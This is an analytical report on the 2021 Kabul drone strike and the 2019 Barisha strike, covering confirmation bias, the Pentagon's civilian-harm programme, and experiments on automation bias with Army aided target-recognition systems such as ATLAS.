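The Corolla is the most common vehicle in Afghanistan, and Just Security's *Reexamining the Fundamentals of the Drone Program After the Kabul Strike* says that Corollas appeared in threat reports all the time. Suppose Kabul had 200,000 cars, one of them held a bomb, and one car in ten was a white Corolla. A perfectly accurate tip that the bomb was in a white Corolla would still leave 20,000 candidates. The tip's likelihood ratio would be 1 ÷ 0.1, or 10. If the tip had a 60% chance of being right, the ratio would be a little over 6.

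This white Corolla stood out because it stopped, at 8:52, at a compound that Central Command believed ISIS-K planners were using. Central Command had as many as six Reaper drones watching the compound that morning. If one visitor in 100 to a real ISIS-K planning house drove a car bomb, the car's match with the tip would raise the probability that it carried a bomb to about 9%. That is far more than 1 in 20,000, but it holds only if the drones were watching the right house.

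McKenzie said in September that the compound was "very definitely" linked to ISIS-K and that rockets flew from it at the airport the next day, though later in the same briefing he said they came from near it. Lieutenant General Sami Said, the Air Force inspector general, led a second investigation. He thought the intelligence was probably sound and that the error lay in tying it to "that house and that car", according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *‘Confirmation Bias’ Cited in Erroneous Strike That Killed 10 Civilians in Afghanistan*. Said told reporters that the cell never tracked the Corolla it should have been looking for, as The Intercept's *No Accountability in Military Probe of Kabul Drone Strike* relates. The cell may therefore have missed a real threat while it followed the wrong car. McKenzie said it had followed nobody else as closely that day because it lacked the resources.

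### Eight hours of errands

The times in the table come from McKenzie's briefing. The last column draws mainly on Just Security and on Schmitt and Mazzetti (2021), two New York Times reporters who investigated the strike.

| Time | What the drones showed | What the strike cell took it to mean | What it was |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8:52 | Two men get out at the compound and receive a bag | Contact with ISIS-K; the airport bomber had used a computer bag | Ahmadi collecting a colleague's computer on the way to work |
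| 9:35 | Three men enter a building | A stop at an unidentified compound | The office of Nutrition and Education International, the American charity that employed Ahmadi |
| 11:19 | The men unload bags and jugs | A match with a new report that an ISIS-K cell leader was dropping off supplies | Aid workers unloading a car at their office |
| 2:00 to 3:47 | Men load the boot | Explosives | Containers of water for Ahmadi's home, where the supply was unreliable |
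| 4:51 | A man walks up to the parked car | A co-conspirator | Ahmadi's cousin Naser, a former US military contractor |
| 4:53 | A fireball too large for the missile alone | Proof of a bomb in the car | Most likely a propane tank behind the car |

Before the missile struck, the cell had seen four apparently incriminating acts: the bag, the unloading, the loading and the meeting in the courtyard. Suppose every bomber would do each of these things, but only one in ten innocent drivers would. Each act then has a likelihood ratio of 10. A team that treats the four acts as independent would multiply their ratios to get 10,000, raising the probability from the 9% based on the compound and the car to 99.9%.

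But innocent drivers who do one of these things tend to do the others too. Somebody who runs errands for an employer collects bags, carries loads and meets people all day. If one driver in ten has a job like that, and no other innocent driver does any of the four acts, the cell learns no more from seeing all four than from seeing one. The combined ratio is then 10, and the probability is about 50%. If the cell was watching the wrong compound, only the tip about the Corolla remains, and the probability is about 1 in 2,000.

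Even this assumes that the cell described each act neutrally. A drone's video shows a man putting a container in a boot, and somebody has to decide whether the container holds explosives. A viewer already convinced that the driver is a bomber will decide that it does, whether or not he is one. That judgement therefore has a likelihood ratio close to 1 and adds as little evidence as the approval of a confirmer who accepts every alarm. Said acknowledged this when he told Stars and Stripes and other reporters that one could read the intelligence as incriminating "but you can also interpret it as benign". The report about the cell leader has the same weakness, because somebody in a city of millions is dropping off supplies at any moment of a working day.

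Some of what the cell saw should have counted against its theory. Ahmadi left the charity's office in the afternoon with three passengers, and American commanders in Iraq had noticed years earlier that suicide car bombers nearly always drove alone. He then dropped the three off one by one, as a man giving his colleagues a lift home would, but a crew expecting a bomb could interpret this as a bomber parting from his helpers before the attack.

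### The last two minutes

At 4:51 Ahmadi backed the car into the courtyard of his home, about three kilometres from the airport, the closest he had been all day. McKenzie said that the car could have reached the airport boundary "in a matter of moments". The commander of the strike cell in Qatar had authority to fire. The rules reportedly required "reasonable certainty" that the target was right and that no civilians would be harmed, a lower standard than the "near certainty" required for many other strikes.

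The cell fired while the car was standing still, partly to protect bystanders, and set its single Hellfire missile to explode inside the vehicle. The missile hit at 4:53. The cell had watched the car for eight hours but had only about two minutes to see who was in the courtyard with it. It reported two men, one in the car and one beside it, but Ahmadi's children were running out to greet him. Three of them died, Zamir (20), Faisal (16) and Farzad (10). The youngest victim, Hayat, was two, according to the advocacy group Center for Civilians in Conflict (CIVIC, 2021).

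Said's investigators found that the video showed a child about two minutes before the launch. He said that the child was "100% not obvious" and that viewers would have had to be looking for one. But looking for children was part of the job, and Just Security asks why the cell had nobody trained to do it. Said later told the Times that two children and four adults were visible nine seconds before the launch. Press reports cited by Just Security suggest that CIA analysts working elsewhere had noticed signs of children and that their warning did not get through in time. The support teams operating the drones could give the cell context only by typing in a secure chat.

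### What the military knew and said

After the explosion, the cell still believed that the car had carried explosives. At a Pentagon briefing the next day, which CNN (2021) broadcast, Major General Hank Taylor called the car "an imminent ISIS-K threat" and cited "significant secondary explosions" as evidence of explosives inside. General Mark Milley, the most senior American officer, called it a "righteous strike" on 1 September. Experts who spoke to the Times and The Washington Post found signs of only one significant blast, the missile's, since walls around the courtyard were still standing and nearby trees had kept some of their leaves. The two newspapers also established that Ahmadi had been carrying water. On 17 September McKenzie admitted that the strike was a mistake.

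The Times later sued for the records of Central Command's first investigation and received 66 partly redacted pages in 2023. According to JURIST's *New York Times releases redacted US military report*, the pages show that the military knew of civilian casualties by 2 a.m., nine hours after the strike, and many of the sworn statements mention concern about such casualties. Fox News' *Afghan family continue to mourn lives lost in botched US drone strike*, citing the Times, reports that the military knew within hours that children were among the dead.

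These records undermine the public statements more than they do McKenzie's account of the decision. Central Command had acknowledged possible civilian casualties about six hours after the strike. An officer could also know that children had died and still believe that their father was a bomber. But Milley gave his verdict more than a day after the military had learned of the deaths. Hina Shamsi, an ACLU lawyer, told the Washington Examiner that the records confirmed that military personnel "saw what they wanted to see and not reality" (*New documents show US knew botched Afghan strike killed civilians within hours*).

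### The inspector general's verdict

Said had 45 days to investigate. He interviewed 29 people under oath, including 22 who had taken part in the strike, and reconstructed the day without relying on the first investigation. His report is classified, but the Pentagon released a one-page summary, the Air Force Inspector General's *Investigation into 29 Aug CIVCAS in Afghanistan* (2021). It blames "execution errors combined with confirmation bias and communication breakdowns" and finds no violation of law, including the laws of war. Said recommended procedures to counter confirmation bias, better sharing of information during an operation, and a review of how strike cells check for civilians.

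Said defended the cell on the basis of what its members knew at the time. Roll Call's *Pentagon investigator finds no crime in Kabul drone strike* explains that in a typical counterterrorism strike, analysts spend days or longer learning a suspect's routine. In Kabul they had hours, a high threat and no source on the ground, because American forces had withdrawn inside the airport. Said concluded, "It was not unreasonable; it just turned out to be incorrect." Army investigators in Iraq had cleared soldiers at checkpoints on similar grounds. But Said also found confirmation bias, and the cell's sincere belief is weak evidence of sound judgement if that belief shaped how its members read each new fact.

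McKenzie said that this "was not a rushed strike" but also that the cell "did not have the luxury of time". Each claim is partly true. The cell had eight hours, which was too short to learn Ahmadi's habits but long enough to find out what was at an address where his car had spent more than three hours. The cell apparently did not know that the address was the office of an American charity, although the United States had been in Kabul for twenty years.

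The size of the threat is a better defence. The airport bombing had killed at least 183 people, and this strike killed ten. If every death counts equally, the decision rule for uncertain evidence favours firing once the probability of a bomb exceeds about 5%. The compound and the tip alone could have met that threshold, provided the compound was the right one. But the rule compares firing only with doing nothing, and the Americans were already using another option. McKenzie said they had closed the airport gates because of the threats. The laws of war also forbid treating a probable civilian as a target, even when the stakes are high.

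Critics objected most to Said's claim that the strike was unique. He limited his recommendations to urgent defensive strikes in cities. A former official who had watched countless hours of drone video replied in Just Security that the crew, unlike a checkpoint gunner facing a speeding car, had used methods the military had refined over many years, and that those methods had failed at several points in one day. Micah Zenko, a political scientist who studies the drone programme, accepted that the airport attack had primed everybody to see another car bomb, but told The Intercept that investigators had made the same recommendations after earlier mistakes.

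The Kabul strike was also unusually easy to investigate. Reporters could visit the house and collect security-camera footage of Ahmadi's day, which they could rarely do after strikes in remote parts of Afghanistan, Yemen or Somalia. Without their reporting, the military might have kept treating the fireball as proof of a bomb. Nobody knows how many other strikes it has counted as successes on similar evidence.

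### Discipline, payments and a team to doubt the target

Said left discipline to the chain of command, which could retrain people, withdraw their qualifications or dismiss them. In December 2021 the defence secretary, Lloyd Austin, accepted his commanders' advice not to punish anyone. The government promised the family condolence payments of an undisclosed amount, according to Axios' *Pentagon review finds no violation of law in drone strike*. McKenzie had warned that delivering money would be difficult with no Americans left in Afghanistan.

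One of Said's ideas was a red team, a group assigned to argue against the prevailing view of a target. Its members would have no stake in the car being a bomb, but to be an independent check they would also need information the cell lacked, such as a list of aid offices or a direct line to the CIA analysts.

ProPublica, an investigative newsroom, reports that the Kabul deaths and a Times investigation of other air strikes prompted the Pentagon's Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response Action Plan of August 2022. The plan set 11 objectives and 133 actions, all to be completed by September 2025. One objective was to reduce mistaken identification and the biases behind it. The Army reopened a school for red teams, which held its first course in 2023, and the Joint Special Operations Command added training on cognitive bias to its mission rehearsals. The DoD Inspector General (2026), the Pentagon's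 internal watchdog, found that other commands still lacked standard training of this kind and a common policy on positively identifying targets.

### The plan since 2025

In February 2025, soon after Pete Hegseth became defence secretary, the Pentagon's acting policy chief and the Army each proposed abolishing or sharply cutting the centre that formed the core of the plan. Hegseth also asked senior commanders to choose among three levels of cuts. None of them supported abolition, according to Defense One's *Senior officers advised Hegseth to keep civilian-protection program. He axed it anyway* (2026). Nine commands chose the mildest option, which would cut 65% of the staff, and two asked to keep the whole programme. Central Command, which had carried out the Kabul strike, warned that cuts would increase the "risk of target misidentification".

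The cuts far exceeded 65%. The programme shrank from nearly 200 people to about two dozen, and Central Command's team from 16 to one. The watchdog found that Hegseth had announced no formal decision by April 2026, yet the steering committee had stopped meeting and the Army had stopped paying for red-team instructors and a database of civilian harm. Turse (2026), in *Hegseth’s War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments*, reports that the centre, cut from 40 staff to nine, developed an AI assistant to speed up its assessments.

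None of the 11 objectives was fully complete by the deadline. The watchdog partly blamed slow hiring and poor oversight before 2025, so the plan was already in some trouble when the cuts began. It also warned that the Pentagon might be breaking federal law, which requires a policy on civilian casualties and a working centre. Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's policy chief, replied that the department had appointed a responsible official and that the centre still had full-time staff. The watchdog answered that the law also assigns specific duties to the official and the centre.

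On the first day of the war with Iran in February 2026, an American strike hit a school in Minab and killed more than 100 children. Early reports blamed outdated intelligence. Just Security's *Congress Can Act Now on U.S. DoD Inspector’s Report* argues that losing the teams that map civilian surroundings makes such errors more likely, and that losing red teams weakens a check on confirmation bias. This is plausible, but current and former staff told ProPublica that nobody can know whether a larger programme would have prevented deaths in Iran.

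In April 2026 Colby proposed restarting the programme with 70 full-time staff, and the commanders supported him. Connecticut Public's *Pentagon explores partially restoring civilian protection program* (2026) reported that the idea was still under consideration at the end of August. *US absent as western powers meet on wartime protections for civilians* (Allam and Rose, 2026) reported that the United States sent no delegation the next month to a meeting at NATO headquarters on protecting civilians, part of an effort it had helped to found. Colby listed the smaller programme's tasks as investigations, reports to Congress and payments to victims, all of which come after a strike has gone wrong. His proposal would also let regional commands rebuild the teams that can question the choice of target before a strike.

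## Target-recognition aids in tanks and infantry fighting vehicles

In Kabul, the people who judged the Corolla suspicious from the video also confirmed that judgement. Aided target recognition (AiTR) software instead marks possible targets for a soldier to confirm. The US Army has tried this on armoured vehicles, where a gunner may have only seconds to check each mark. Psychologists have tested how people respond when some of the marks are wrong.

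### How ATLAS works

Without such an aid, a crew searches by eye. General John Murray, who headed the command that develops the Army's new equipment, recalls doing this in a Bradley infantry fighting vehicle (*The Bradley Fighting Vehicle Is Getting a Deadly Upgrade*, The National Interest). He and his gunner each searched part of the battlefield through separate sights, then searched each other's part in case the first person had missed something. In a tank, once the crew has found a target, the gunner centres the sights on it, selects the ammunition, measures the range with a laser and fires. The crew repeats all of this for the next target.

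In October 2020 the Army showed reporters a faster method, a prototype called the Advanced Targeting and Lethality Aided System (ATLAS), at Aberdeen Proving Ground in Maryland. C4ISRNET, a military technology news site, describes how it worked. An infrared camera on top of the turret rotated constantly and fed its images to a machine-learning program. ATLAS displayed close-up pictures of the program's detections in a column down the left side of a touchscreen. When the operator touched one, the turret swung the gun towards the target, and the fire-control software recommended a type of ammunition and whether to fire a single shot or a burst. The operator could then pull the trigger, change the settings or disengage.

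Dawne Deaver, who led the project, said soldiers would always decide whether a target was a threat. A Breaking Defense reporter who tried the touchscreen saw dummies of enemy soldiers and vehicles in its column of targets, along with a real pick-up truck. Fighters sometimes mount weapons on pick-ups, so there was some reason to list it. But most pick-ups belong to civilians, and a thermal close-up shows little about who is driving.

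A wrong classification could also affect the choice of weapon. When the reporter touched a picture of infantry, the system selected a burst of shells that would explode among the soldiers. For a vehicle, it recommended one armour-piercing round. The system did not yet rank the pictures by danger, but the Army planned to add software that would show the operator which targets to deal with first. That ranking would influence which pictures a hurried gunner examined at all.

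The Army wanted speed because the side that sees and fires first usually survives a tank battle. In its demonstration video, the Army claimed that an operator with ATLAS could engage three targets in the time it now takes to engage one. Suppose a crew needs 12 seconds per target and spends four of them deciding whether it is hostile. At three times the speed, the crew has four seconds per target, so the gunner could still spend four seconds on that decision only if aiming, ranging and loading took no time.

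The Army also hoped that one person could serve as both commander and gunner. That would remove the second search Murray described, in which another person looked over the same ground through a separate sight. The Breaking Defense reporter doubted the plan for a different reason, that a crew might need someone free to interpret information from drones and other vehicles. By then, 44 soldiers had tried the system, none of them with live ammunition.

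### From the prototype to the Bradley

Five years later the Army was still experimenting. According to Breaking Defense's *BAE to debut AI-powered target recognition on Bradley, AMPVs* (2025), the arms company BAE Systems planned to show a new aid at two Army exercises beginning in January 2026, one using the Bradley and the other the Armored Multi-Purpose Vehicle, a tracked carrier. BAE had no Army contract for the aid at the time. In a separate series of Army experiments, recognition software had identified one target, and the general in charge hoped it would learn to tell several apart.

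BAE had to retrain its software for ground vehicles because most of the military's existing images came from drones and satellites looking down. A gunner sees a tank from the side, often with a hedge in front of it. The company generated the new training images in a battlefield simulator, which can easily show a tank from every angle. But in the experiment that Ratches reported, simulated scenes predicted false alarms in real scenes poorly, so trials on real ground matter most for measuring false alarms. Don Widener, a BAE executive, said that soldiers with target recognition always beat those without it in tests, but he gave no error rates.

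The Army has also put recognition software on small drones that an infantry squad can launch. Lafontaine (2025), in *C5ISR Center research connects aided target recognition with small UAS*, describes a trial in California in which a drone took off, flew to an area, searched it and sent back possible targets without further human help. A squad leader liked being able to choose which target to nominate for attack. The Army had not yet issued the technology to its troops. The drone finds targets beyond the squad's line of sight, so the soldier who confirms one may have only the drone's pictures to judge by.

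### What "98 percent" leaves out

Murray said 98% accuracy in identifying targets was "not unimaginable" if the Army trained the algorithm properly on the right, uncorrupted data, but he cited no test. The National Interest quotes him saying this, but earlier in the same article it makes the stronger claim that he described an aid that could identify targets in milliseconds with 98% accuracy.

Even a measured accuracy of 98% is hard to interpret without the base rate, the share of objects that are threats. Suppose a sensor scores 10,000 objects, ten of which are threats. A program that never raises an alarm is 99.9% accurate because it is right about the 9,990 harmless objects, but it misses all ten threats. A program that is wrong about 2% of the threats and 2% of the harmless objects is less accurate, at 98%, but finds nearly all the threats. It also puts about 200 harmless objects on the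 gunner's screen, so only about one picture in 21 shows a real threat.

The figure also depends on what the testers showed the software. In a request quoted by The National Interest, the Army asked industry for better detection and false-alarm rates in infrared images, and mentioned targets hidden in tree lines and a shortage of relevant data. *Visualizing Uncertain Real Time Threat Information* (2024) warns that current algorithms perform poorly in complex, changing surroundings that no set of training images can fully represent. Streets full of civilian traffic are one example.

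An aid's average accuracy can hide such failures. *Meaningful Communication but not Superficial Anthropomorphism Facilitates Human-Automation Trust Calibration* describes an experiment in which students used an aid to identify ships through a simulated periscope. The aid was always right in clear weather, right half the time in haze and always wrong in fog. Its overall accuracy of 50% would have misled a user in clear weather and in fog, and a test on clear days alone would have given a figure of 100%.

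An accuracy figure for the software alone also doesn't measure how well the gunner and the software perform together, which is what matters on a battlefield. Experiments have found that a flawed aid can make people worse at the task than they are without it.

### False alarms and misses in a gunner's seat

In *The Effects of Imperfect Automation on Concurrent Performance*, Chen and Terrence (2008) studied a job the Army was then planning, in which a tank gunner would also run a ground robot. In this Army Research Laboratory experiment, 24 students sat at a simulated gunner's station and rode along a route for 15 minutes at a time. On each ride, they had to shoot ten hostile figures and report ten civilians. They also answered questions over a simulated radio and looked for targets through the robot. Depending on the version of the robot task, they only watched its video, supervised it as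 it drove itself, or drove it with a joystick.

A recognition aid showed the direction of hostile figures with a red dot on the screen and a vibration from a waist belt. It was right 60% of the time for both groups of 12 participants, but its errors differed. For one group it cued all ten hostile figures and gave eight false alarms, while for the other it cued only two of the ten and gave no false alarms. The table shows the average share of each kind of target that participants detected from the gunner's seat.

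| Target and type of aid | Watching the robot's video | Supervising the robot | Driving the robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile, aid with false alarms | 78% | 55% | 64% |
| Hostile, aid with misses | 61% | 53% | 50% |
| Civilian, aid with false alarms | 33% | 44% | 32% |
| Civilian, aid with misses | 58% | 47% | 41% |

The first group missed between a fifth and almost half of the hostile figures, although they could have found them all by following every cue. The second group got only two useful cues per ride but still found five or six of the ten figures. Chen and Terrence call the habits behind these results compliance, which means acting when the aid raises an alarm, and reliance, which means taking no precautions when it is silent. False alarms weaken compliance, and misses weaken reliance because a user who knows the aid can miss targets keeps searching when it is silent.

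How far people adjusted varied with how they had rated their own ability to concentrate and switch between tasks in a questionnaire. Those who rated themselves highly tended to ignore the aid that gave false alarms, even when its alarms were correct, and did better with the aid that missed targets because they searched for themselves. Those who rated themselves poorly followed the alarms, which helped when every hostile figure had one. They also took the absence of an alarm to mean there was no target, so they did badly when eight out of ten hostile figures had none. At the same 60% reliability, some users therefore ignored the aid and others relied on it too much.

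Chen and Terrence suggest that people use an aid when they trust it more than they trust themselves. But the confident and unconfident groups rated their trust in the aid similarly, so they probably differed in how much they could manage without it. With only 12 people per aid, the experiment is better evidence that such differences exist than of their size. It had no group without an aid, but Chen and Terrence cite a review by other researchers, based on other tasks, which found that an aid was worse than none when its reliability was below about 70%.

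The aid never pointed at civilians, so participants noticed them only by looking around. In every version of the robot task, the group with false alarms noticed fewer civilians, although the difference was clear only among people who rated their own concentration highly. In an earlier experiment by the same researchers, gunners with a reliable aid also noticed fewer civilians than gunners with none. An aid can thus help a gunner find enemies but make the gunner less likely to notice civilians nearby. The researchers did not report how often participants shot at civilians.

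### Marks on houses

Monfort, Graybeal and colleagues (2018), in *Reliability requirements for augmented reality in visual search tasks*, compared aided and unaided search. Participants clicked on every tank in pictures of grassland, first without help and then with six versions of an aid that placed tank icons in the scene. The versions ranged in reliability from 25% to 100%. The aid's errors were tanks without icons for one group and houses with tank icons above them for the other. The researchers analysed results from 140 participants (83 students and 57 workers recruited online).

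When the aid left some tanks unmarked, people never did worse than they had without it. They searched for longer and found the unmarked tanks. When the aid put icons on houses, even only a few, people missed more real tanks than they had without any aid, although every real tank had an icon. Overall, the group with false alarms was more than four times as likely to miss a tank as the group with missing icons, and twice as likely to click on something harmless.

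As the number of false icons rose, participants accepted more of them and also overlooked more of the correct ones. This differs from the familiar cry-wolf effect, in which people stop heeding alarms. Participants also spent less time on each picture and reported less mental effort, and Monfort and colleagues think many gave up. The participants trusted the aid about as much as the other group did, so they seem not to have noticed how much worse they were doing.

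"Reliability" also meant something different for each group. At 25% reliability, the group with missing icons saw 36 tanks, nine of which had icons, so the figure was the probability that the aid detected a tank. The group with false icons saw nine marked tanks and 27 marked houses, so the figure was the share of marks that were correct. This second group also had far fewer tanks to find, which may explain some of its misses, because people tend to stop searching early when targets are rare.

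Even that worst aid had a higher share of correct marks than Cazares's cargo scanner (15%) or the 98% accurate program in the example above (about 5%). If soldiers react as these participants did, an aid with good test scores could make a crew miss more tanks where tanks are rare. Soldiers have much stronger reasons to keep trying than a student earning course credit, but Monfort and colleagues expect their effort to fade on a long watch when contact with the enemy is rare.

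The harm was greatest with distant tanks, which are hard to see and are where a gunner most wants help. A gunner can reject a mark on a nearby house at a glance, but at long range the mark may be the clearest thing in the picture and is difficult to check against the blurred shape underneath.

### Finding someone is not identifying them

A cue may correctly show where a person is without showing whose side they are on. *Aided target recognition visual design impacts on cognition in simulated augmented reality* (2022) reports a test with 40 active-duty American soldiers in virtual-reality headsets. On each trial, a virtual soldier approached among civilians, and the participant had to decide from his camouflage whether to shoot him or let him pass. Half of these virtual soldiers were friendly. The experimenters blended the friendly and enemy patterns in varying proportions, so some uniforms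 were clear and others were almost an even mixture. They also asked participants to report a civilian who appeared at a window.

Each participant did the task with a yellow box around the approaching soldier, with a soft yellow glow around him, and with no aid. The aids also wrongly marked about a third of the civilians. Neither aid helped the participating soldiers notice the approaching figure sooner or judge him more accurately, and neither clearly reduced their ability to spot the civilian at the window. One reason the aids made no clear difference is that figures emerged from only four places, so participants soon learned where to look. Another is that the yellow box didn't show whose uniform the figure was wearing.

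The soldiers shot 31% of the friendly soldiers and let 15% of the enemies pass. Most of the mistaken shootings happened when the camouflage was ambiguous. With the clearest patterns, the soldiers were slightly more likely to let an enemy pass than to shoot a friendly soldier. The tendency to see an enemy when uncertain resembles what happened at the Iraqi checkpoints, and an aid that only points at people does not correct it.

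### Who follows wrong advice

An aid that offers an identification raises the problem of automation bias more directly. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) tested for this bias in 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had seven or ten seconds to say whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile from features such as the shape of its wings and tail. They then received advice labelled as coming from an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The advice was right or wrong at random. Some participants read that the adviser had been tested extensively, and others that its testing was still under way.

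People changed their answers in 23% of the rounds with advice. After AI advice, those who knew least about AI changed about 20% of their answers, compared with 25% for people with some knowledge and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn attribute the 25% rate to overconfidence among beginners, who know enough about AI to expect good results but too little to expect its failures. Participants who got every practice aircraft wrong changed their answers over 25% of the time after AI advice, compared with 18% for those with perfect practice scores. Some of these changes were corrections, so the rates don't measure how often the advice misled people.

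Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 young, university-educated civilians from the earlier experiment. The comparison covered the easier rounds, in which participants could check the advice against the picture. When the AI was wrong, the cadets switched to its answer an estimated 8% of the time and the civilians 18%. The cadets also changed their answers almost twice as often for a well-tested adviser as for an untested one, whereas the civilians changed theirs almost equally often for both.

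Kahn and colleagues report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of rounds, and they conclude that people distrusted the algorithm more often than they over-trusted it. The 45% figure probably overstates the distrust. The analysis covers 516 of the cadets' roughly 520 easier rounds with AI advice, so it appears to include rounds in which the AI recommended the answer the cadet had already given. A cadet who kept a correct answer in such a round would count as having rejected the advice.

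The comparison also can't show that military training caused the difference. The cadets identified 77% of the practice aircraft correctly. The civilians identified 52%, which is hardly better than guessing, so they had good reason to take advice. The statistical analysis adjusts for practice scores, but not for every difference between cadets and other students. The civilians also took the test in 2022, three years before the cadets. Horowitz told Defense One that training to reduce automation bias could work, but that the cadets' training was probably not typical of the military.

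In one experiment, serving troops were wary of targeting information from AI. Shereshevsky (2026), in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, describes the study, which he ran with two colleagues using a replica of a real targeting system. According to the abstract in Schneier (2026), in *AI for Military Support*, the 2,015 participants were Israeli military personnel. They were less willing to approve a strike when the information came from the AI system than when it came from human intelligence officers, especially if many civilians might die. More detail about the evidence removed the difference. Shereshevsky warns against relying too much on one study. Willingness to approve a strike also doesn't show that the decision is correct, and an explanation that wins approval for a bad recommendation does harm. The Australian Army Research Centre reports that participants in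 its own simulations of lethal decisions may sometimes have given an aid's data no weight.

Differences in workload may explain why these results seem to conflict with the gunnery experiment. Horowitz and Kahn's participants had one picture to judge and gave their own answer before they received advice. Chen and Terrence's participants had to attend to a road, a robot and a radio. They probably relied on the aid more because they had no attention left to check it than because they thought highly of it. People who say they distrust AI may therefore still depend on it when they are busy enough.

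The effect of cues also depends on how tired the operator is. *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing* reports an undersea threat-detection experiment in which cues did not improve alert participants' performance. With cues, detection did not decline as participants tired. But tired participants were more confident in their false alarms, and a confident person has less reason to ask for a second opinion.

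### Remedies and their evidence

The simplest remedy is to raise the software's threshold, which produces fewer false marks but more misses. The crew might still find as many targets, because Monfort's participants made up for missing icons but not for false ones. Some sensors under development would let soldiers set the threshold themselves. A soldier who fears missing a tank will naturally choose a sensitive setting, and may miss more tanks as a result. Monfort and colleagues therefore recommend limiting the setting or training soldiers in its effects. They also suggest that an aid that is unreliable at long range should mark only nearby targets and leave the crew to search for distant ones.

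Another remedy is to tell users how often the aid is wrong. *The Effect of Informing Participants of the Response Bias* describes a simulated mine hunt in which experimenters changed the aid's false-alarm rate partway through and told only one group. The informed group trusted the aid more and stayed about as ready to report a mine when the rate changed, whereas the uninformed group's readiness shifted with the rate. However, informing users did not make up for a high false-alarm rate, which left participants worse at telling mines from other objects than they were with no aid.

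A display could also show how confident the software is about each mark. According to the augmented-reality study, evidence from medical imaging suggests that this makes people less likely to fix on the marked spot and overlook the rest of the picture, but people easily misread colours and shading that stand for probabilities. The soft glow was a candidate because it could fade when the software's confidence was low, but soldiers scored it 45 for frustration, compared with 36 for no aid, and some said it hurt their eyes. The experimenters now favour a separate indicator beside an ordinary box. This indicator would still depend on the software's estimate of its own reliability, which is least trustworthy when the object is unlike anything in the training images.

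Asking people to judge before they see the cue has more direct support, though from medicine. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* compares ways of showing computer marks to people searching breast X-rays. A "confirm" mode, which used the marks to check the person's own search, led to fewer missed cancers than marks that appeared automatically, and did not increase false alarms. People missed 21% of cancers in this mode, compared with 32% in a separate experiment where they used the marks interactively. In a tank, a full search before any marks appeared would lose most of the time that ATLAS was meant to save. A quicker version could show the gunner where to look but hide the software's classification until the gunner had chosen hostile, civilian or unsure. The gunner's judgement would then be more independent of the software's, although both would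 still rely on the same camera.

Trainers could also add false cues to the display so that users keep checking what it marks. The evidence for this is indirect. Kahn and colleagues cite a review which found that people over-relied more on an aid that was always highly accurate than on one whose accuracy varied. Monfort and colleagues showed all their participants a very bad aid during practice, because trust drops sharply the first time an aid fails, but they had no comparison group without that experience. The false cues would have to be confined to the simulator. If the vehicle's weapons were loaded, a false cue on a real truck could get the truck's driver killed, and the experiments on false alarms suggest that extra ones could make the crew worse at finding real targets.

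Armies also try to measure whether soldiers trust an aid too much or too little. *Trust in AI and Autonomous Systems* describes a US Army project that collected measures of trust from more than 80 soldiers and produced a questionnaire for AI weapons. Questionnaires alone could miss misplaced trust, since people in both the gunnery and the tank-icon experiments reported similar trust but behaved very differently. Counting how often soldiers accept marks that the testers know to be wrong would be more informative. Responsibility for the results also extends beyond the gunner. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, points out that an organisation's procedures and training can lead people to trust a system too much.

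Limiting the gunner's workload may help more than any change to the screen, because checking the aid's alerts takes attention. In Chen and Terrence's experiment, gunners whose aid gave false alarms found 78% of hostile figures when they only had to watch the robot's video, 64% when they had to drive the robot and 55% when they had to supervise it. Chen and Terrence based the gunner's robot tasks on an Army workload model in which the gunner had the most spare time, but even in that model the gunner sometimes stopped looking for targets to control the robot. The Army also hoped ATLAS would allow smaller crews and let one person operate several robots. If the Army uses the time an aid saves to give the gunner a second job, the gunner will have less attention for deciding whether a pick-up truck on the screen is a threat.

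## Barisha, 2019: a vehicle found by software and a strike ordered by a commander

Recognition software can also draw attention to a vehicle that nobody was looking for. On the night of 26 October 2019, American special forces raided the hideout of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State, in the Syrian village of Barisha. He blew himself up during the raid. A few hundred metres away, American helicopters fired on a van, killing two cousins, Khaled Mustafa Qurmo, 27, and Khaled Abdel Majid Qurmo, 30, and maiming their friend Barakat Ahmad Barakat, a farm labourer with five children.

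The software's role became public only in 2026, in Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*, a history of the Pentagon programme of that name, which applied image recognition to drone video. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an analysis for the monitoring group Airwars, retells Manson's account. By that account, most American surveillance was aimed at the compound when Maven's software detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander then called in the attack.

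Shabibi takes this vehicle to be Barakat's van. That is probably right, but more than one vehicle alarmed the Americans that night. General Kenneth McKenzie, who commanded the operation and later the one in Kabul, described the van as "one of the vehicles that displayed hostile intent".

### The military's account and the evidence against it

NPR's *Pentagon Says 2 Men Killed In Baghdadi Raid Were Combatants* (2020) gives both sides' versions. Barakat said the cousins were driving him home and had bought coffee on the way when a helicopter fired on them without warning. The men got out, and one collapsed with shrapnel in his legs. Barakat was holding him when the helicopter fired again, killing both cousins and tearing off Barakat's right hand. He can use only two fingers of his left hand.

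Captain Bill Urban, a spokesman for US Central Command, said a helicopter had fired warning shots but the van "proceeded towards the helicopter and accelerated". The crew then fired on the van, and fired again when the men ran towards the compound without raising their hands. Military investigators concluded that the men were enemy combatants, though none had opened fire and the military found no evidence that they had weapons. Urban said a condolence payment would not be appropriate for people who had shown hostile intent.

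NPR's *Pentagon files reveal flaws in U.S. claims about Syrian casualties* (2023) reconstructs the last minute before the strike from a redacted copy of the investigators' June 2020 report, which NPR sued to obtain. At 11:26 p.m. troops saw the van approach a junction where they had fought combatants moments earlier. It turned towards the compound, with American ground troops about 344 metres ahead, and drove 165 metres without anyone trying to turn it back. At 11:27 an aircraft fired warning shots across the road some 15 to 20 metres in front of the van, then hit the van as it kept moving. NPR calculates that even at 15 mph the driver had only two or three seconds to react on the unlit road.

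At that speed, the van would have taken about 25 seconds to cover the 165 metres and would still have been nearly half a minute from the ground troops. Unless it was going much faster, the Americans had time to fire a warning farther ahead of it and see how the driver responded. They had fired two volleys near the village at the start of the raid to keep civilians indoors, but Barakat said he and his friends had seen no such warning.

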